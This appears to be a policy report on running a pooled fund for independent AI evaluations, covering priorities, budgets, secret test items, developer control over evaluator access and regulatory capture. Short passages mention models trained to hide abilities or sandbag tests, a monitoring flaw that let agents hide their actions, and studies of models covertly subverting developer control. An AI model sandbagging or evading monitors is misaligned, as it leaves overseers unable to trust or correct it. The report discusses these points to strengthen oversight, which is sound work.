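The main dispute about the fund's priorities is whether to concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, or to cover everyday harms as well. This overlaps with a dispute about what evaluators should examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) contrasts narrow evaluation, which tests the model itself, with broader evaluation, which studies the model's effects on people once a company has put it to use.

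One argument for testing for catastrophic risks first is the size of the possible harm, which is why AISI has given priority to chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Catastrophes are also hard to reverse. A court can compensate someone whom an AI system wrongly refused a job, but it cannot undo an epidemic. A test of one frontier model is useful for every product built on it, whereas a test of one employer's hiring system reveals little about another employer's. Employment and insurance also already have regulators, while few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

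Kalkar and colleagues reply that everyday harms are already happening and much more common. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Many of these harms depend on how an organisation uses the model. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent evaluation. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's authors, gives two more examples in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an AI agent that judges contested insurance claims and an AI system that helps drivers navigate. No ready-made test exists for either.

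A focus on catastrophes can also exclude other serious harm. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a biological attack, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports that in January 2026 Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the chatbot heavily. Harm of this kind would not meet the bill's criteria, however often it happened.

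*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that a technical list of risks is less objective than it looks, because people choose which risks to name and measure. It also argues that treating risk as a technical problem draws attention away from rights and from remedies for those harmed. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people. The center is also concerned that industry proposals may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

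Tests that cover everyday harms can still fail to be useful. The centre's own example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to change what employers do. Cost is also a problem, because testing 1,000 deployed systems at $100,000 each would cost $100 million, well over the example fund's whole budget. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the cost by testing only the riskier uses.

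Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum represents frontier developers, which would prefer a short list of risks that they already test for. Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, a company that helps organisations test the AI systems they deploy, so a broader remit could bring it business. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to leave the decision to the board.

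The board could start by asking who can fix the harm. If a model encourages self-harm or manipulates users across many products, the frontier developer can retrain it. AISI already studies some of these risks, including manipulation of people's beliefs. If instead an insurer's instructions cause an agent to reject valid claims, only the insurer can correct those instructions. A fund financed by frontier developers should therefore test regularly for everyday harms that come from the model, and examine only a few deployed systems until the companies that use them also pay into the fund.

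### Authority over design and over resources

The right to choose tests is little use without the means to run them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish "design authority", which is control over what an evaluation tests and how, from "infrastructure authority", which is control over the computing power, data, money and model access the evaluation needs.

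Outsiders controlled the resources and all or part of the design in four of twelve evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that concerned African languages, users or institutions. In one of these, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, but a team in Barcelona designed and analysed the study. The analysis ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, so a shortage of computing power was not what kept the African hospitals out.

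African researchers led the design of the other eight projects. In five of them, the researchers had no infrastructure of their own. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, relied on computing credits from five short-term sources, for example. In the remaining three, African teams controlled at least some of the resources. Only Uganda's Sunbird AI and South Africa's SAfriSenti controlled both design and resources, and only they achieved a high degree of independence. Teams that controlled only the design achieved partial independence at most.

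Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion. But Adan and colleagues found a similar division of labour in three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the last test, but the public reports do not record it running a model in any of the three.

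Poverty does not fully explain this division, because the reports do not record Canada running a model either. It is also unclear from the documents whether the two countries chose these roles. In the last test, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could judge answers in Kiswahili, but other institutes controlled the scoring tools.

An evaluation fund could divide authority in the same unhelpful way. Its civil society members might win a vote to test for fraud in Kiswahili, but the staff might then have no money for the test or score the answers with a tool built for English. The board should therefore attach a budget to every priority it adopts. People who know the risk should help write the scoring rules as well as the questions.

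### How two health institutes set their agendas

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) and the Health Effects Institute (HEI) both plan their research in public, though their boards treat funders very differently. By law, PCORI must identify national priorities and then draw up an agenda of research projects. It must consider factors such as how many people a disease affects and where evidence is missing. Before the board votes on the priorities or the agenda, the public has 45 to 60 days to comment.

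The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) adopted its first priorities in 2012 and replaced them in 2021. Congress can also add priorities by law, and in 2019 it required PCORI to include maternal mortality and intellectual and developmental disabilities. This is a reasonable model for setting the fund's legal minimum, although a legislature could also use that power to please a developer.

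PCORI has a separate methodology committee of up to 15 appointed experts, plus the heads of two federal health research agencies or their designees. The committee writes the scientific standards for the institute's research, and the board votes on them after public comment. If the board rejects them, they go back to the committee. An evaluation fund could copy this rule, so that board members who disliked a demanding test could ask for changes but could not write an easier one.

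HEI works to five-year plans and consults its sponsors, scientists and others when it prepares them. A fixed plan gives researchers time to build expertise and makes it harder for a sponsor to get an unwelcome topic dropped halfway through. But a frontier developer that released a model every two months would release about 30 in that time.

The fund needs a shorter cycle for choosing specific risks than for setting broad priorities. The board could set the priorities for three years and choose the risks every autumn. It might publish a draft list in September, take comments for 45 days and vote in December. If a new danger appeared in March, the board could change the list immediately, as long as it published its reasons and took comments afterwards. Developers would probably send the longest and most technical comments, so the board should judge comments by their evidence, not their number.

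### When is a test worth its cost?

A test is worth funding when its result could change a high-stakes decision. Economists measure this benefit as the *value of information*, which is the expected loss from the best decision without the test minus the expected loss from the best decision with it.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Developer A's new model can carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Releasing a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of damage on average. Stronger safeguards would prevent the damage but cost $200 million, including the cost of delay. Without a test, the expected damage from release is $100 million (5 per cent of $2 billion). This is less than the cost of the safeguards, so releasing the model without them is cheaper.

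Suppose that a $2 million test identifies 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. It would have a 13 per cent chance of flagging the model, so the expected cost of safeguards would be $26 million. There would be a 1.5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it, for an expected $30 million of damage. The total is $56 million instead of $100 million, so the test is worth $44 million before its own cost.

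| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best decision without a test | Value of the test before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | $0 |
| 5% | Release | $44 million |
| 20% | Add safeguards | $36 million |
| 95% | Add safeguards | $0 |

The test has no value in the first and last rows because its result would not change the decision. At 1 per cent, most warnings would be false alarms, so even after a warning, safeguards would cost more than the damage they were expected to prevent. At 95 per cent, safeguards would make sense even after a reassuring result. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes assessors as concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold for action.

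Under this method, testing for an everyday harm can return almost as much per dollar as testing for a catastrophic one. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an insurer's AI agent wrongly rejects claims worth $60 million a year, and replacing it with human reviewers would cost $25 million. The expected loss from keeping the agent is $18 million, so without a test the insurer would keep it. A reliable test would reduce the expected loss to $7.5 million, because the insurer would pay for reviewers only if the agent was faulty. The test would be worth $10.5 million, so if it cost $500,000, it would return $21 for every dollar spent, compared with $22 for the cyber test.

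These comparisons depend heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If that chance is 5 per cent, the cyber test is slightly better value than the insurance test, but if it is 1 per cent, the cyber test is worth nothing. People who disagree about the danger of AI will therefore disagree about the ranking even if they accept the method. Adding up losses in dollars also treats a wrongful rejection as equally bad for a rich customer and a poor one, and gives no weight to rights.

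The board should therefore not choose its tests by formula. It could require anyone proposing a test to explain which decision the result might change, who would make it and what result would change it. A test has no immediate value if the developer will release the model anyway and no regulator can stop it. Miranda Bogen, who leads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, has similarly said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast. The board should exempt exploratory work from this requirement, because nobody can say in advance which decision an unknown risk would affect.

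### Dividing $60 million

The example fund could divide its annual budget, excluding administration, into four parts. The last column shows the split if core tests take 80 per cent and the other parts shrink in proportion.

| Purpose | Planned budget | Budget if core tests take 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Core tests of every covered model | $30 million | $48 million |
| Risks chosen each year | $15 million | $6 million |
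| Incidents | $9 million | $3.6 million |
| Back-checks and new methods | $6 million | $2.4 million |

If each of the five levy payers releases six models a year, the core budget provides $1 million per model, and the larger budget would provide $1.6 million. The extra money could pay for longer and more thorough tests. Developers might welcome the change too, because core tests are predictable.

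Spending 80 per cent of the budget on core tests would leave much less for everything else. Suppose the fund had planned to spend $10 million a year testing for five new risks from frontier models, at $2 million each, and $5 million a year testing ten deployed systems, at $500,000 each. It could then test for only two of the risks and test four of the systems. If an incident investigation cost $1.5 million, the fund could pay for two a year instead of six.

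Back-checks would shrink the most. If they received two thirds of the last part of the budget, the fund could repeat 13 per cent of its core work, by cost, under the original plan, but only 3 per cent with the larger core budget. To deter an evaluator that could gain $200,000 by softening a report, the penalty would then need to be $6 million instead of $1.5 million, even if every back-check were accurate. The larger penalty is 80 per cent of what an average evaluator receives from the fund in a year.

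The fund could improve its core tests without taking money from the rest of its budget. If 20 of the 30 releases were minor updates, it could spend $400,000 on a short check of each and $2.2 million on a full evaluation of each of the other ten. The total would still be $30 million. If a short check found an unexpected change, the fund could pay for a full evaluation out of the incident budget.

Unspent money for incidents should carry over, because a bad year may follow a quiet one. Without a limit, though, the fund could build up a large reserve while turning down useful tests. It could keep up to two years' worth of incident money, or $18 million, and move the rest to back-checks.

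### Public priorities and private test items

The board should publish its priorities so that people can comment on them and developers have time to reduce the risks listed. It should keep the test items private, just as schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret.

If Developer A had the exact questions, it could train its model to answer them without making the model any safer. On tests for dangerous abilities, where the developer wants a low score, it could train the model to fail the known biology questions while leaving most of its dangerous knowledge intact. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which models were made to hide specific abilities or aim for a particular score.

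If the board announced that it would test whether models help with fraud against older people, and a developer responded by teaching its model to refuse such requests in general, the fund would have reduced the risk before any test began. Training on the test items themselves is different, and evaluators can detect it by mixing older items that may have leaked with new ones of the same difficulty. If the model handles 85 per cent of the old items safely but only 60 per cent of the new ones, the developer has probably trained on the old ones, deliberately or by accident.

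When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record every private test item. The evaluator should therefore replace most items before it tests that developer's models again, and keep the rest to compare models over time. If a biology test has 300 items and experts charge $500 to write each one, replacing 200 of them would cost $100,000, a tenth of the average core budget for a model.

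Secrecy also makes bad tests harder to notice. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an assessor who wants to repeat a test may need the exact prompts and scoring rules. The scientific committee and the back-checkers should therefore see every item under a duty of confidentiality. The fund could publish the general method and a few sample items with each report, and release the rest once evaluators had stopped using them, except for any that could help someone carry out an attack.

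## How could a developer still control an evaluation it does not pay for directly?

A pooled fund chooses and pays the evaluator, but the developer still owns the model, the computers that run it and the records of its training, and it employs the people who built it. Even a well-designed secret test cannot run unless the developer supplies the model. The developer can therefore decide which versions an evaluator sees, how long the work lasts, which employees may talk to the evaluator, what the public report leaves out and whether the evaluator can return.

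METR's experience shows that a developer can keep some control over an evaluation without paying a fee. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on the GPT-5.6 Sol model before publication. That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They still reported several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.

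Developers also control how long evaluators have to test a model. In 2025 OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which cites the Financial Times.

The version of a model that an evaluator receives determines which dangers it can find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers' safety practices, that outside testers had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

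### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilot agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the announcement at length. Apollo Research and Transluce also published terms of their own, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

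| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Access | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | "Deep access" to models and systems |
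| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Unclear; Apollo generally charges a market rate | None; OpenAI covers computing | Unclear |
| Interviews | Some contact with staff; rules unclear | Only employees whom OpenAI authorises | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers; rules unclear |
| Publication | May publish findings; other terms unclear | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact | One report, which OpenAI may redact; nothing on internal-only models | Will publish lessons as the work proceeds |

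METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR could do excellent work on this run and still learn nothing about the others. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

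Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

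Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or speculation, but it also lets OpenAI block Apollo from publishing a true statement that Apollo has no other way to prove. Apollo can still say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

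Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this wording hardly limits what OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full report, including results on internal-only models, but the committee is part of the organisation under examination. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

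Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a fund should not count it as an independent evaluation.

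### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who can speak only to approved staff may therefore miss questions it should ask.

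Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each evaluator and kept the final say over much of what they could investigate. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but pointed out in thezvi that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, recalled that evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. He had asked colleagues why evaluators needed to negotiate after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

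OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the evaluators would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. These are reasonable defences of a pilot, but they do not explain why OpenAI promised more in September.

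The argument became public again in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the evaluation as part of training one model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

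The two accounts are compatible. Chen described generous access to one training run, and Meinke complained that it covered only one. If the access stays that narrow, Apollo cannot test the claim about internal use, which would require records of how OpenAI's staff have used its models. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. But neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI blocked the work or the two were still negotiating.

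### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic pledged employee-level access before OpenAI did, and it has given that access to six METR researchers, whose assessments it cannot block. OpenAI gives METR access to one training run. METR is equally competent and secure at both companies, so the difference in access must come mainly from the developers.

Anthropic does not treat every evaluator this way, since it can still stop SecureBio from publishing. Its arrangements are also voluntary, so it could offer METR less the next time they negotiate.

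### Terms for every levy payer

Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators usually get non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they recommend standard terms. A fund could write one agreement for all its levy payers. A voluntary fund could put most of the terms into its membership contract, but some of them need a statute.

| Term | Rule for every levy payer | What a contract could secure | What needs a statute |
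|---|---|---|---|
| Standard access | The same access for every evaluator doing the same kind of job | Access to members' models, records and staff | Access to developers that refuse to join |
| Minimum testing time | 20 business days for a full evaluation | A promise to wait, and publicity if a developer breaks it | A general ban on earlier release |
| Redaction | A closed list of grounds and a ten-day deadline | The whole rule | Protection from lawsuits for evaluators who follow it |
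| Record of disputes | Publication of each request, answer and reason | The whole rule | A regulator's duty to respond to refusals |
| Employees | Freedom to discuss safety with evaluators without reprisal | A promise that employees could enforce in court | Fines for retaliation, and protection at developers outside the fund |
| Obstruction | Penalties that rise with repeated breaches | Loss of a deposit | Fines based on turnover |

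The access clause should describe a standard instead of listing systems, because a list would soon be out of date. METR proposed a suitable standard in October 2026, according to Mother Jones. Under it, evaluators would ideally have access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. This might mean only the model and its raw reasoning for a short biology test, but for an investigation of deceptive behaviour it would also include training code, internal messages and records of how staff use the model.

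The 20 days should start when the evaluator has everything it needs. If Developer A gave access to its model on one Monday but did not supply the raw reasoning until the next, the period would begin on the second Monday. If Developer A then replaced the model with a substantially different version, the evaluator would get extra time. Twenty business days is almost half of a two-month release cycle, so a minor update should need only a short check. A statute should also let developers release urgent safety fixes immediately and give evaluators access afterwards.

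Apollo's agreement forbids OpenAI to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This is hard to enforce, because OpenAI could have a legitimate reason for a redaction and also want to avoid embarrassment. A closed list of permitted grounds would avoid arguments about motive, because only the content of the passage would matter. The developer would have ten business days to mark passages and give a ground for each, and the evaluator could publish anything the developer left unmarked. An independent adjudicator would settle disputes within five more days. The evaluator would show where it had removed text and could explain how this affected its conclusions.

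The record of disputes could build on Transluce's agreement, under which Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If every evaluator published such a log during its work, readers could check a complaint like Meinke's against a reply like Chen's, and compare how often developers refuse requests.

Employees need protection because they know about problems that no document records. Apollo must log its formal conversations with OpenAI's staff, which may discourage them from speaking candidly. The dismissal of Balesni and his two colleagues may also make other employees hesitate to talk to an evaluator. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but does not list outside evaluators among the permitted recipients. A fund's contract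 could let employees sue if a developer broke its promise not to retaliate. A legislature could go further and require courts to treat a dismissal soon after an employee talked to an evaluator as retaliation unless the developer proved otherwise.

Contractual penalties would be small for companies of this size. Suppose Developer A, with an annual turnover of $20 billion, deposits $6 million with the example fund. Losing the deposit would cost it 0.03 per cent of turnover, whereas the maximum fine for refusing the European Commission access, 3 per cent of turnover, would be $600 million. A voluntary fund cannot simply demand a much larger deposit, because American courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the expected harm. In either system, a developer should be free to dispute a request in good faith. Obstruction would mean disobeying the adjudicator's decision, destroying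 records, giving false information or punishing an employee.

### What developers can reasonably protect

Developers have good reason to limit access, because a criminal or foreign government that stole a model could use it without safeguards. This risk justifies making evaluators work on the developer's premises and devices, as METR and Redwood did over the summer, and forbidding them to copy the model. It also justifies background checks, but OpenAI's approval of each Transluce team member could let it exclude a known critic. The fund could run the checks itself and let the developer object only on specific security or conflict-of-interest grounds. A developer can usually monitor the devices it owns, so it should also restrict the logs to its security staff to prevent managers from following the investigation as it develops.

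An evaluator may later examine a company's rivals, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the evaluator's team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The fund could also require those people to wait before working on a rival's models. The public report could leave out a training method but still describe how it affected the model's behavior.

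Customers' conversations may contain medical details or business plans, so the developer could remove names and other identifying details before an evaluator reads them. The evaluator should choose the sample, because the developer could otherwise leave out the worst cases. If removing details would make a case impossible to understand, one or two members of the evaluator's team could read the original on site.

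If a report had to wait for the developer to fix the flaws it describes, the developer could delay it by working slowly. The report should therefore come out on time, without the details that could help an attacker. If an evaluator discovers how to get past a safeguard against biological weapons, the public needs to know that the safeguard failed, but the evaluator could give the steps only to the developer and the responsible government agency. For an ordinary software flaw, the developer could have up to 90 days to fix it before the evaluator publishes the details, a common period in cybersecurity.

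### Binding money to access

A developer could accept all these terms and still stop cooperating after a harsh report. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their essay for the Council on Foreign Relations that companies now decide for each release whether to grant access. They propose that any agreement combine multi-year funding with access to models, including internal ones, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

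In the example fund, Developer A might sign a three-year agreement to contribute $36 million and provide standard access throughout. If it then refused that access for its next model, it would be breaking a publicly signed contract. Under the present system, it could decline to invite the evaluator again without giving a reason.

If refusing access ended the whole agreement, Developer A could do so to escape its remaining payments, and the fund would lose both its access to the model and a fifth of its budget. The duties to pay and to give access should therefore last for the same period but remain legally separate, so that Developer A would still owe the money if it blocked access and would still owe access if it stopped paying. It could place each year's contribution with a trustee in advance, which would save the fund from having to sue for the money while paying evaluators.

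A contract still cannot make a developer renew. The fund could open talks a year before the agreement expires and publish the developer's answer, which would at least stop the developer from leaving quietly. Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body goes further, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. Once that condition applied, a developer that withheld a model from evaluators could not deploy it there. But 30 calendar days include only about 21 business days, so a full evaluation that takes 20 business days would leave almost no time for delays. The condition would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

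## How could the firms that pay capture the fund, and what would prevent it?

A contract can stop a developer from quietly leaving a pooled fund, but a developer that stays may still try to sway the fund's decisions in its own favour. Capture is a lasting shift in a body's decisions, away from its public purpose and towards the interests of a group it deals with. One lenient decision doesn't prove capture, because an honest fund will sometimes reach conclusions that developers like.

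### Two accounts of capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account of capture, argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes or fix prices, and the industry gives politicians votes and money in return. A small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large public whose members each lose a little.

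Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back new competition from trucking. The limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

His account makes capture easy to allege, because a critic can point to almost any decision that benefits an industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture must first say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still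 does some good, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation. A weakly captured fund would therefore be worth repairing.

The priorities and methods published before testing could define the public interest for an evaluation fund. A shift away from them might then be visible in the fund's records. For example, Developer A's full evaluations might shrink from 20 business days to 12 over three years while its rivals' stayed at 20. A threat to stop paying, a job offer to the official who set the timetable, or a private request for shorter tests might be evidence that the developer intended the change and acted to bring it about. The change could also have an innocent explanation, such as a better method that takes less time.

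Few critics could apply this test unless the fund kept good records. It should log every contact between levy payers and its staff, and give reasons whenever it shortens or drops an evaluation. Even then, intent is hard to prove. The budget cuts at the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, clearly changed it, but they count as capture only if audit firms helped bring them about. An evaluation fund should therefore fix rules that are open to abuse without waiting for proof of abuse.

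### Withholding money

The simplest way to pressure a fund is to stop paying it. Suppose the example fund still collects $60 million a year, but its five developers now contribute according to their size. It plans to spend $30 million on core tests, an average of $6 million on each developer's models. If membership were voluntary and a developer left, the fund would save that amount.

| Developer | Share of budget | Annual contribution | Saving on its core tests | Gap if it leaves |
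|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | $21 million | $6 million | $15 million |
| B | 25% | $15 million | $6 million | $9 million |
| C | 20% | $12 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| D | 12% | $7.2 million | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| E | 8% | $4.8 million | $6 million | None; the fund saves $1.2 million |

If Developer A left, the fund would lose more than a third of its budget. Even after saving money on Developer A's tests, the fund would be short by the whole amount it had planned to spend on the risks it chooses each year. The other four developers would have to pay 38 per cent more to fill the gap. Developer B's bill would rise from $15 million to almost $21 million, which would give it a reason to leave too.

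Developer E contributes less than its own tests cost, so its threat to leave would put no financial pressure on the fund. Contributions based on size therefore give the most power to the largest developer, whose models may need the most scrutiny. Equal contributions of $12 million would reduce that power, but Developer E would pay two and a half times as much.

A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving the fund, but they could still pay late or persuade the legislature to repeal the levy. A reserve of $21 million would replace Developer A's contribution for a year, but the fund would need seven years to build it by saving 5 per cent of its budget each year. Developers could also argue that a large reserve showed the levy was too high.

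A multi-year budget prevents payers from bargaining over money every year, but a legislature can still revoke it. In July 2025 the US Congress took back $1.07 billion that it had already approved for the next two fiscal years of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a non-profit that supported public radio and television and depended entirely on federal money. Two weeks later the corporation announced that it would close, according to Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding* (2025). An evaluation levy that passed through the Treasury would face a similar risk, so the law should send it directly to the fund, and a trustee could hold the reserve.

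### Lobbying over budgets and appointments

A developer that has to pay the levy can still lobby for a smaller one. The obvious target would be the agency that approves the fund's budget, and all five payers would have a reason to lobby it together.

A formula fixed in law would give the agency less to decide, but it could soon be out of date. If the cost of testing rose by 20 per cent a year and the levy stayed at $60 million, after three years it would buy only about what $35 million buys now. Developers could also change their accounts to suit the formula. A levy on capital spending, for example, would reward a developer for renting data centres instead of building them. The law could set a minimum budget that rises with the measured cost of evaluations and let the agency approve more but not less. Developers would then lobby over how to measure the cost, but that dispute would be narrower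 and more technical, and outsiders could check the claims made in it.

Developers that influenced board appointments could affect the fund for longer than a budget cut would. Dividing the power to appoint board members among several authorities makes it harder for developers to win a majority, but it also gives them more authorities to lobby and makes delays more likely. A developer that could not get a friendly candidate appointed might settle for an empty seat, which is another reason to allow temporary replacements.

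The fund's chief executive and senior staff may matter more than some board members, because they prepare the budget and describe each evaluation to be commissioned. The board should fill these posts through open competition and ask candidates about recent contacts with levy payers. These steps would not reveal a candidate who shares the developers' views, and excluding people for their opinions would create another bias.

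### Hiring staff and supplying expertise

Developers can offer the fund's staff better-paid jobs. An official who hopes for one may avoid a dispute with a developer, even if that developer has promised nothing. If staff took these jobs, the fund would also lose the people who know most about where its evaluations are weak.

But the evidence on such job moves is mixed. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the SEC, the American securities regulator, and found that, on the whole, the prospect of a private job seemed to encourage tougher enforcement. Lawyers who win difficult cases show future employers their skill, and an AI tester could similarly build a reputation by finding a serious flaw. But a law firm that defends companies benefits from strict enforcement because its clients then need more help, while a developer gains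 no such benefit from strict evaluations of its own models.

A cooling-off period would make officials wait before joining a firm that pays the levy. A private fund would face California's limits on such terms, and an agreement among developers not to hire these officials could break competition law. A statute could solve both problems. The waiting period would still deter some good applicants, so the fund should pay officials while they wait. Paying three departing officials for six months, at salaries of $300,000 a year, would cost $450,000.

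Better salaries would address the cause more directly. Paying 20 technical staff an extra $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or 7 per cent of the example fund's budget, and developers could still outbid the fund. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest offering scholarships in return for service, as American intelligence agencies do to compete with private employers. Scholarships would bring in people early in their careers, but the fund would still need a few staff who have tested frontier models before.

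Developers can influence those experts without hiring them. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see problems as the industry does. People accept arguments more readily from those they identify with, look up to or know socially. If the fund's staff learned their trade at AI companies and relied on those companies to explain every new model, they might come to see weak tests as normal.

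In-house experts would let the fund check what developers tell it. Ten experts at $500,000 each, including computing, would cost $5 million a year. But most would probably come from those same developers, and their knowledge would quickly become outdated because developers keep many new methods secret. The fund could hire university researchers and security specialists alongside former employees of developers, and seek an outside opinion when all its experts agree with a developer.

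Nguyen and colleagues would go further and ban industry money from the process that defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers could instead pay for shared testing tools and lend engineers to build them, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that produces AI benchmarks. In the example fund, a government or foundation would then pay the scientific committee that sets the methods. Separating the money would protect the standards, but the people who build the tools would still influence what evaluators can measure. For example, if a shared tool recorded only a model's final answers, evaluators could not use it to study the reasoning behind them.

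### Going to court

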